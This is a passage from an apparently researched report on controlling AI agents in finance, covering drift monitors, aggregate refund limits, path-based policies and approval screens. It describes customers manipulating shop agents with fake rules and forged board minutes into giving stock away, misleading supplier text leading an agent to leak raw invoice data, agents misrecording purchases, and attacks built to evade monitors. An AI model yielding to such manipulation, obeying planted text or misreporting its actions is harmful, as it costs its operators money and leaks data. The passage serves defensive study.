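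The researchers tested *M*₂ in their second simulation, which is separate from the credit one. Decisions fall into eight categories, one of them prohibited, and each monitor sees 400 decisions per step. In half of the 200 test episodes, the behaviour drifts in two stages. Decisions first shift among the seven permitted categories for 70 steps, then start moving into the prohibited one. A violation occurs when the prohibited category exceeds 10% of decisions.

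A simpler monitor watches only the share of prohibited decisions. The researchers set both monitors to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. Both eventually distinguished drifting episodes from normal ones perfectly, but *M*₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor.

Most of that lead comes from the first stage of the drift. For 70 steps, *M*₂ can detect a change that the simpler monitor cannot, because no decisions have yet moved into the prohibited category. Had the behaviour gone straight to prohibited decisions, *M*₂ would not have had this head start. The paper says that the drift was constructed deliberately, and claims only that *M*₂ can help when the overall pattern changes before prohibited decisions appear.

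The test also makes early warnings look more reliable than they might be in a bank. In the simulation, a violation always follows a shift among permitted categories. Real decision patterns also change for harmless reasons, such as when a bank launches a product that attracts younger customers. *M*₂ could raise an alarm each time, and staff might start ignoring it, much as Knight's staff ignored the router's emails. The researchers propose comparing *M*₂ with several simpler drift tests on real data, and until someone does, there is no good reason to choose *M*₂ over them.

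*M*₂ can also miss harm completely. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from people with thick files and 1,000 from people with thin files, and expects to approve 60% of each. It then approves 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. If the categories are just "approve" and "refuse", *M*₂ stays at 1 because the total is still 1,200 approvals. Splitting each category by type of file would expose the change, but someone has to think of that split beforehand.

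The expected pattern can also be wrong. If a bank bases it on a year when it was already refusing too many thin-file applicants, it will get a high *M*₂ for as long as it keeps refusing too many.

### A steady decline rate that hides a shift

Aldridge and Krawciw built a synthetic example in which the total a bank monitors hides the problem. A fraud model approves or declines payments, which arrive in batches of 1,000. About 4% of the payments are fraudulent, and about 30% come from one segment of customers, such as those in a particular area. Belonging to the segment is unrelated to fraud but is a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race.

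The model assigns a loss of 1 unit to missing a fraud and 0.1 to declining a legitimate payment. If the chance of fraud is *p*, the expected loss is *p* for approving the payment and 0.1 × (1 − *p*) for declining it. Declining has the lower expected loss when *p* is above about 9.1%, so the model declines payments above that threshold.

After 300 batches, the bank retrains the model, and the new version wrongly treats membership of the segment as a sign of fraud. The bank then adjusts the model to keep the overall decline rate unchanged, which Aldridge and Krawciw describe as standard practice. By their formula, leaving random error aside, a payment that the old model would have given a 5% chance of fraud gets 9.6% from the new model if the customer is in the segment and 3.1% if not. The new model declines the payment at 9.6% and approves it at 3.1%.

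| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Overall decline rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fraud losses per payment, in cost units | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Legitimate payments declined in the segment | 11.2% | 25.4% |
| Legitimate payments declined elsewhere | 11.2% | 5.3% |

A batch contains roughly 960 legitimate payments, about 288 of them from the segment. Before the change, the model wrongly declines about 32 payments in the segment and 75 elsewhere. Afterwards, it wrongly declines about 73 in the segment and 36 elsewhere. The total rises only from 107 to 109, a change too small to stand out.

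An *M*₂ monitor that sorted decisions only into "approve" and "decline" would not have detected this change either, because the proportions stayed the same. Nor would a limit on total declines. The bank's effort to hold the total steady helped hide the shift, since the extra declines in the segment would otherwise have raised the overall rate.

Aldridge and Krawciw tested several alarms on the example. In the 200 batches after the change, the alarms on the overall decline rate, fraud losses and the total cost of the model's mistakes never went off. The total cost barely moved because missed fraud dominates it, and each false decline counts for only a tenth as much as a missed fraud.

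The alarm that worked best, after 13 batches, measured how far off the model was when it made a mistake. For each wrong decision, the monitor divides the cost of the mistake by the difference between the predicted and actual cost of declining the payment. For a legitimate payment that was declined, this ratio is 9.1% divided by the fraud probability the model gave it. A payment given a 10% probability was a close call, with a ratio of 0.91, while one given 30% has a ratio of 0.30.

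The monitor calculates an overall ratio for the last 20 batches, which fell from 0.769 to 0.745 as more of the wrong declines came from payments far above the line. The bank can use the monitor without knowing in advance which segment is affected. Once the alarm goes off, staff can break the results down by segment. In this case, the ratio for the affected customers had dropped from 0.77 to 0.58.

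The change in the overall ratio is small, though, and detection is less certain when the model relies less on the segment. When that reliance was two-thirds of its original strength, the monitor caught 83% of cases. Setting the alarm at four standard deviations below normal instead of three roughly doubled the average delay, from 18 batches to 35.

A bigger difficulty is that the monitor needs data on which decisions were wrong. Aldridge and Krawciw suggest waiting for chargebacks (payments reversed after customers dispute them), which takes weeks. But a declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, because no money moved. To find its false declines, a bank would need other evidence, such as customers' confirmation that they tried to pay, or a small random sample of payments it lets through despite the model's decision. The simulation avoids this problem because the researchers know which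 payments were fraudulent.

The monitor also compares the model with its own past behavior. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that monitoring for drift will therefore not reveal unfairness already present in the approved model. They want an independent review of the costs assigned to each type of mistake, and of their effects on different groups, before a bank puts the model into use.

If a bank did record false declines by segment, a rise from 11% to 25% would be obvious without any special statistic. All the decisions pass through the bank's own systems, whereas the orders in the Flash Crash came from many firms. The bank can retrain the model within days, but that won't help a customer who has already missed a rent payment.

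### Disparate impact under US law

US lawyers say a policy has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group without a legitimate justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the legal idea closest to the problem in both simulations, where nobody intended to disadvantage anyone.

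The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" under which a lender could be liable for a disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for the regulation, proposed removing the test.

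The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, adopted the proposal unchanged. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July. Under the rule, the Act does not prohibit neutral practices unless a lender uses them as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Act, which refers to discrimination but not to the effects of a lender's actions. It argued that the earlier rule had relied only on legislative history, including a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts and agencies were free to consider effects. It was also concerned that lenders might consider race or sex to avoid liability, or might not use cheaper and more innovative methods because they could not predict the effect on each group.

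The agency received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Many opponents argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The simulations give this some support, since both models would pass a test of intention. One industry commenter countered that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The thin-file example weakens that argument, because the bank turns away good customers and never learns that they would have repaid.

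Under the revised rule, a deduction for thin files would not violate the Act unless the lender meant it to disadvantage a protected group, however large the gap in approvals. A short credit history is not itself a protected characteristic, so even under the old rule a claim would have needed evidence that the deduction fell more heavily on a protected group, such as people of a particular race. The bank could then have defended the deduction as a legitimate way to manage risk.

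De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues (September 2026) and Aldridge and Krawciw (November 2026) published after the new rule took effect, but both still give disparate-impact liability as a reason to monitor decisions. The rule weakened that reason but did not remove it. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* adds that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and other states have strict anti-discrimination rules of their own. A bank that operates nationally may therefore still need to measure approval gaps, and guidance on model risk is a separate reason to do so.

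The federal rule could also change again, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the 1974 Act covers disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reported on 12 November that the CFPB has urged the judge to uphold the rule. A second lawsuit, announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), is before a federal court in Massachusetts.

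Even if the challengers win, people refused credit in the meantime may have no claim under the Act. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. According to the article, any return of disparate-impact liability is likely to apply mainly to future lending. It adds that courts have not yet settled what a lender must do to show good faith under the revised rule.

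## Small payments and discounts that add up to a large loss

Losses from payments, refunds and discounts are easier to measure than unfair lending, because a bank can add them up in one currency. The bank can then cap the total, but the cap only helps if it counts the right amounts over the right period. Some of the clearest evidence of how an agent can lose money in small steps comes from an office shop.

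### A shop run by an AI agent

In 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent running on its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 operate a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic instructed the agent to make a profit and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

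The agent decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and chat with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop for an hourly fee. It also played the wholesaler, without the agent's knowledge.

Employees persuaded the agent to issue numerous discount codes, and it let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, a heavy block of metal that employees had started ordering after one of them requested it as a joke. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

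A discount of that size can make a profitable product lose money. In a made-up example, an item that costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.50 earns 50 cents. With 25% off, it sells for about $1.88 and loses about 12 cents, so every extra sale adds to the loss.

Discounts caused only part of the shop's overall loss. The steepest fall in its value came when the agent bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. A manager could have spotted that mistake from the cube order alone. The agent also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

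The discounts and gifts are closer to aggregate harm. The agent was allowed to set prices, and few managers would object to one colleague getting a dollar off a drink. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to such requests.

### An AI manager and fixed procedures

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a better-run shop. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item and collect payment from customers before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything.

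Anthropic also prompted the agent to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most.

Anthropic had less success with another change, which was to add a second agent as chief executive. This agent set sales targets and decided whether to grant the first agent's requests to treat customers leniently. The shop's concessions then changed as follows.

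| Concession | Change after the AI manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Anthropic says that the refunds and credits gave up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. In an invented example, the shop starts by granting 100 discounts of $1 and 20 refunds of $5, costing $200 in total. After the same percentage changes, it would grant 20 discounts and 60 refunds, for $320. A manager who tracked only discounts would see a large improvement while the shop gave away more money.

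The AI manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, and concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite the manager. A bank that uses one agent to approve another's refunds could have the same problem if both run on the same model, because the reviewer may accept the same bad arguments.

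Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The cause is hard to identify because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

Some of the remaining problems had little to do with the amount of money. For example, no sensible spending limit would have stopped a $260 contract that fixed the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to agree to it until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

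### A newsroom tries to get everything free

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a tougher, three-week trial in which the newspaper's staff were the customers. The first version of the agent, which again used Sonnet 3.7, refused unsuitable requests while only a few people were talking to it, but began granting them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

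One reporter needed more than 140 messages to persuade an AI agent running a shop to make everything free for two hours. A colleague then cited a fake company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. The shop lost more than $1,000, even though a person had to approve each purchase.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and an AI manager, and it could place orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while it refused to cut prices. Then the same reporter produced fake board minutes suspending the manager's powers. The agents at first treated the minutes as probably fraudulent, but later accepted them and made everything free again.

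The $80 limit applied to the agent's purchases but not to the prices it charged, so an agent could obey the limit on every order and still give away all its stock. A bank could make the same mistake if it capped an agent's refunds but let it waive fees without limit.

Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said the original business did so well after six months that it became a bit boring (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*), though he was assessing his own company's product.

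Fortune's staff tested a newer Andon Labs agent before a conference in June 2026. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests some progress since the newsroom trial. But when about 25 editors and reporters sent it dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

### From an office shop to a bank

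The shop is useful evidence because the agent handled real sales, and people who stood to gain from its concessions kept asking for more. A bank's agent would be in a similar position if it could refund charges, waive fees or improve loan terms. Customers who found an argument that worked could tell others.

The size of the shop's losses is a poor guide to what a bank might lose. Many of the shop's customers were trying to make it fail, and Anthropic deliberately added no new defences against manipulation. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to Claude users. A bank would normally separate approving payments from making them, and reconcile its accounts every day.

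In other respects, a bank may face more danger than the shop did. The shop could lose only its stock and a modest amount of cash, while a bank's agent might deal with thousands of customers at once. Anthropic's employees eventually got bored with asking for discounts, but fraudsters who were making money would be less likely to stop.

### Paying twice on one approval

The agent in Fortune's test recorded purchases that had not happened. An agent can also fail to record a payment that went through, because it has not received the confirmation. If it sends the payment again, the customer pays twice.

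Banks often protect payments with single-use tokens, digital permissions that stop working after one use. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why these may not prevent duplicate payments. In its example, a user approves one $500 transfer. The system issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the reply. The agent requests the transfer again, and the system issues a new token because it has recorded only that the first one was spent. Both tokens are valid and each is used once, but $1,000 leaves the account instead of the approved $500.

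The researchers ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions, to test how often agents would propose an equivalent action again. The agents did so in 4,036 of 10,152 runs, or 39.8%.

| What the agent faced | Runs in which it proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58% |
| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
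| Another agent took over, or the system restarted | 24% |

These percentages apply only to payments with an uncertain outcome, because the researchers built uncertainty into every run. If one payment in 1,000 had an uncertain outcome, a bank's agents making 100,000 payments a day would face about 100 such cases and repeat roughly 40 of them. Some of those repeats would be correct, because a payment that timed out may never have gone through, and an agent that never retried would leave some bills unpaid.

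The researchers' solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the approval. The record identifies the user, the exact action, the account or other target, and the confirmation the user gave. It also holds a budget, the number of times the agent may carry out the action, which is one for the $500 transfer.

1. When the agent requests permission, CapLease looks for an existing record of the same action and confirmation. If it finds one, it returns that record and adds nothing to the budget.
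2. Before the payment goes out, CapLease marks the budget as in use and attaches a fixed reference key. It does this in a single step, so if two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. The payment system returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the payment as complete.

If the receipt is lost, the agent can retry only with the original key. The payment system matches the key to the earlier payment and returns that result without moving more money. A user who wants to send another $500 has to confirm again, which creates a new record.

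CapLease allowed no duplicate payments or other repeated effects in the main tests, including 12,000 in which the researchers killed and restarted the process. The extra steps took less than a millisecond on average. An ordinary ledger on a central server did equally well when it kept the same records, so a bank may not need CapLease itself.

CapLease depends on the payment system recognising a repeated key, and duplicates occurred in a test where the receiving system did not. CapLease must also recognise when an agent words the same request differently. With matching rules written for each tool, it missed about 3 of 324 equivalent pairs, compared with 45 before the rules were added.

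The protection also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers wrongly labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. A bank that mislabelled its payment tool could lose the protection entirely, and it cannot simply reverse a second payment once that payment is final.

CapLease stops an agent from using one approval twice, but it doesn't limit how many approvals the agent can act on. For example, it would not stop an agent from wrongly refunding 2,000 customers once each if every refund had its own approval.

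### A limit on each action and on their sum

Aldridge and Krawciw propose two limits for agents that deal with customers. The first is a per-action limit:

*v*(*a*) ≤ *κ*(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *v*(*a*) is its size, such as the amount of a refund, and *κ*(*s*) is the size above which agent *s* must send an action to a person for approval. The limit applies however confident the agent is, because it can be certain that a customer deserves a refund and still be wrong.

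The second is a total limit over a rolling period:

Σ *v*(*a*) ≤ *K*(*s*)

The sum covers everything the agent has done in the last day, week or other chosen period. If it exceeds *K*(*s*), the agent may not act alone again until someone reviews the case. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the agent's development team to review both limits. They also suggest scoring the severity of actions that involve no money, such as suspending an account. They have not tested the limits in a bank or a simulation.

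Suppose a bank lets an agent refund up to €100 at a time. A fault makes the agent accept claims it should refuse, and it pays 2,000 of them a day, averaging €60 each. The bank loses €120,000 a day, though no refund exceeds the limit. Lowering the limit to €80 might not stop any of these refunds.

A total limit of €20,000 stops the agent after 333 refunds, totalling €19,980, because the next one would bring the total to €20,040. At an even pace, that takes about four hours. The bank has to check the total before it pays, as US brokers must under Rule 15c3-5. If it acts only after the limit is breached, it also pays the 334th refund. That adds only €60 here, but a bank relying on a daily report would pay out far more.

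The sum also needs to include every way the agent can give money away. If a bank counted refunds but not fee waivers or account credits, it could see the same shift as the office shop, where refunds rose as discounts fell. Discount codes are harder to count because their cost depends on how many people use them. The bank could count each use, or cap the number of uses when the agent issues the code.

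### Ten agents, a midnight reset and €19,000 a day

If the bank runs ten copies of the faulty agent and gives each its own €20,000 daily limit, together they can pay out almost €200,000 a day without any copy exceeding its limit.

| Controls in force | Refunds in a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, €100 per refund only | 2,000 | €120,000 |
| One agent, with a €20,000 total limit | 333 | €19,980 |
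| Ten agents, with a €20,000 limit each | 3,330 | €199,800 |
| Ten agents sharing one €20,000 limit | 333 | €19,980 |

A shared limit fixes this, as long as the agents cannot all read the total at the same moment. If the total is €19,940 and ten agents each see room for one more €60 refund, their refunds bring it to €20,540. The bank can prevent this by reserving the money in one indivisible step, much as CapLease does with its budget.

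One faulty agent can use up a shared limit and stop the other nine from paying genuine refunds. The bank could add a smaller limit for each agent. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend watching both each agent's total and the combined total, particularly when the agents depend on the same model, since a supplier's update could change them all at once.

The time at which the count restarts also matters. Suppose a single agent's daily total resets to zero at midnight and the fault begins at 8 p.m. The agent reaches the limit at about midnight and again at about 4 a.m., having paid out €39,960 in eight hours. Aldridge and Krawciw's rolling sum avoids this because it still counts the evening's refunds after midnight.

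A rolling daily limit above €19,000 would not stop an agent that pays out €19,000 in refunds every day. Over 30 days, the agent would pay €570,000. If genuine refunds normally total €12,000 a day, the bank would have overpaid by €210,000.

The bank could add a rolling weekly limit of €100,000, compared with a normal week of €84,000. If the fault began after a normal week, the limit would stop the agent on the third day, when the overpayment had reached about €16,000. But an agent that paid only €14,000 a day would stay under both limits and overpay by €60,000 in a month. The bank would need to check whether customers were entitled to a sample of refunds to find a loss that small.

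Lower limits would catch smaller faults but also interrupt genuine refunds more often. If a system failure charged thousands of customers twice, the bank would want refunds to rise suddenly, so it would need staff ready to review the case quickly and raise the limit.

A long halt could also cause legal problems. Aldridge and Krawciw note that under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank typically has ten business days to make a preliminary decision on a customer's claim of an error. Stopping the agent does not extend that deadline.

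### How US banks add up cash transactions

Banks in the United States already add up small cash transactions to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The rules, which implement the Bank Secrecy Act, require banks to report cash transactions above a threshold that has long stood at $10,000. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than the threshold in one business day. It totals cash coming in separately from cash going out.

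A customer who deposits $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day has therefore made a reportable deposit of $12,000, even though no cashier received more than $4,000. The rule adds up each customer's transactions across branches, and a bank could do the same for its refund agents. If ten agents each refund €90 to the same person, that person receives €900, although every payment is under the €100 limit. That total is too small to trigger the shared €20,000 limit, but it would trigger a limit per customer.

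The cash rule has the same weakness as the midnight reset, because the count starts again each business day. A customer can deposit $9,000 on five successive days, $45,000 in total, without triggering a report under this rule. US law partly covers the gap by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. Banks must also report suspicious activity, and Aldridge and Krawciw give the deadline as 30 days after a bank detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

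Those extra rules are aimed at people who are trying to hide something. A faulty agent that refunds €19,000 a day isn't trying to hide anything, so the bank needs to add up its refunds over a longer period to catch it. The cash rule also only requires a report, which the bank can file after accepting the customer's third deposit. A later report may be soon enough for an investigator tracing the money, but a refund agent would still be paying out in the meantime.

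## Permitted steps that complete a forbidden task

A cap on refunds works because the harm is a sum of money, but an agent can also do harm with one small action if that action completes something its user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Misleading text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to email report.csv to the auditor.

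Suppose an agent is allowed to send emails and is asked to send a file with an unremarkable name to an auditor, who is an approved recipient. The email would still disclose data that the user wanted to keep inside the company. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action that is permitted by itself completes a forbidden task. A local violation is one that a reviewer can recognise from the request alone, such as a transfer to a banned recipient.

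### Two identical requests

If the agent had followed its instructions and put only the totals into report.csv, it would have made the same request, to email report.csv to the auditor. A check that uses only the request therefore can't allow the permitted email without also allowing the forbidden one. Blocking both would stop the agent from doing its job.

A company could scan the attachment and might recognise raw invoice rows. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that this is only a partial answer, because a content filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot detect that the agent wrote the email after reading confidential data about a deal. A one-line recommendation to sell a share might contain no confidential figure and still be based on one.

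The agent had valid permissions to read invoices, write files and send emails. The harm came from how it combined these actions, as in the Santander taxonomy's control-plane failures.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take account of the agent's path, meaning the steps it has taken so far. They define a policy as a function with four inputs:

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, *Σ*) → a number from 0 to 1

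*A* is the agent's identity, including attributes such as its registered purpose. *P* is the path, and *s*\* is the agent's proposed next step. *Σ* is the organisation's state, a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy.

A policy for the invoice task could return 1 if *s*\* is an external email and *P* shows that the agent copied raw rows into the attachment, and 0 otherwise. The two identical requests would then get different results because the agent reached them by different paths.

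Ordinary access control fits the same formula, returning 0 if the agent has permission for the proposed type of action and 1 if it does not. The result depends only on *A* and the type of *s*\*, not on *P* or *Σ*, so it is the same whatever the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat access control as a special case of a path-based rule. It is still useful, since an agent without permission to send emails cannot email the invoice rows.

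Software rarely has to recheck the whole path at every step, because it can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, and update them as the agent works. One proposed policy scores each attempt to send data outside by dividing that highest sensitivity by the maximum on the scale. If the scale runs to 10 and the agent has opened a file rated 8, every later external message scores at least 0.8. A limit on total refunds works similarly, with the sum of past refunds as the running value.

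Other rules depend on the order of events. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against rules about earlier events. A rule can test whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, whether something has ever happened, or whether a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. A bank could use the last kind to allow a large transfer only if the customer has confirmed their identity and nobody has changed their phone number since.

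The shared record *Σ* matters when the steps belong to different agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial institution with an information barrier between its advisory and trading businesses. An advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule that applies to it, and the institution can detect the problem only by combining their paths.

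The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's shared record can lag when many agents act at once, so the software may miss some breaches of a barrier. The software's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has tested whether they match the real probability of a violation.

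The way the proposal combines policies could also block work that none of them would have stopped alone. It multiplies together the chances that each policy is not violated and subtracts the result from 1. If ten policies each return a violation probability of 0.1 for the same step, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done before using them to block anything.

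### A trade without independent approval

A path can also break a rule because a step is missing, whereas in the invoice example the agent took a step it should not have taken. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that researches the market, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Each step may comply with its own rules, but the firm requires someone independent to approve the trade between the analysis and the execution. Checking the four steps one at a time would not reveal that this approval is missing.

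The paper comes from the model risk team at Barclays, although it does not necessarily reflect the bank's views. It proposes using a finite-state machine, a simple program that is always in one of a few defined states and moves between them when particular events occur. For bank transfers, the program starts idle and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager does not approve the transfer within 60 seconds, the program can report a violation.

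The time limit starts when the agent calls the transfer tool, so the bank has to hold the payment until the manager approves it. Similarly, US brokers have to check their total exposure before an order goes out.

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. This is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a bank, because versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing on live systems.

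### Tracing where a file came from

A rule about raw invoice rows works only if the software can find out what went into report.csv. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and their effects directly, and never uses the agent's own description of its work. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor gives it the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

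ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent copies the raw rows into one file, merges that file with another and attaches the result, the attachment's ancestry still includes the raw rows.

Tracing the output to the raw rows doesn't settle the question, because the permitted summary also comes from them. The monitor has to establish whether the agent added up the rows or copied them, and compare that with the user's instruction. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another monitor that can block an email based on where its content came from.

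Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to violate the user's instructions. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 matching points where the next action was harmless, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

They then ran two small language models as agents, with and without the monitor blocking every violation and unknown.

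| Agent's model | Monitor blocking actions | Malicious runs with an unsafe effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 48.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 5.8% | 88.3% |

The monitor greatly reduced harm with little loss of useful work. Most of the benefit depended on its record of earlier steps. The full monitor caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations in the test, but only 16 without that record. With the record but no ancestry links between files, it caught 48.

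The test gave the monitor a complete record, which a bank may not have if an agent uses a supplier's systems. With part of the record removed, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. It also returned "unknown" more often, and because it blocked those cases, the share of harmless runs that finished fell to 76.7%. When attacks were designed to evade the monitor, it caught 60. These results come from variations on 24 attack scenarios, not from real organisations.

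### Violations that appear only when runs are compared

A simpler cumulative rule also worked well with a live agent. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had agreed to share a limited amount of information. Each disclosure was within the limit, but together they exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs without a guard. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, there were still 20 violations in 60 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and didn't block any of 120 harmless runs. An agent running on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

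Even a monitor that has the agent's complete path can miss some violations. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant is allowed to say when someone is free but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the only difference is that the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing the runs shows that the choice depends on information the assistant was not supposed to use. At a bank, the confidential meeting might be about an unannounced takeover.

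Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot catch this kind of violation if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The rule forbids a difference between two runs, so any single run complies with it, and flagging that run would be a false alarm.

The researchers also asked nine language models to review the scheduling example. Eight never blocked it when they reviewed one action at a time. When the models could compare both runs, eight flagged all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17.

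A bank could look for such violations by running the agent twice with only the hidden reason changed. It could also prevent them by giving the scheduling agent the free and busy times without the reasons. The second option is simpler, but the agent then can't use the reasons for legitimate purposes, such as deciding which meeting is less important and can be moved.

### Four approval screens

Many companies rely on a person to catch what automatic checks miss. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

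A request for approval may also omit an important part of what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that shows an ordinary command to build a program but doesn't indicate that the command will also read the user's private security key.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person approved or refused 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions across the study. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some came at the end of tasks of up to 12 steps.

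The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of earlier events. The fourth organised the same facts as the third around the action's consequence. In the invoice case, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the events that supported this description but did not label the email a violation.

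| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

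Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. People who had only the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so approval based on that description alone is a weak safeguard.

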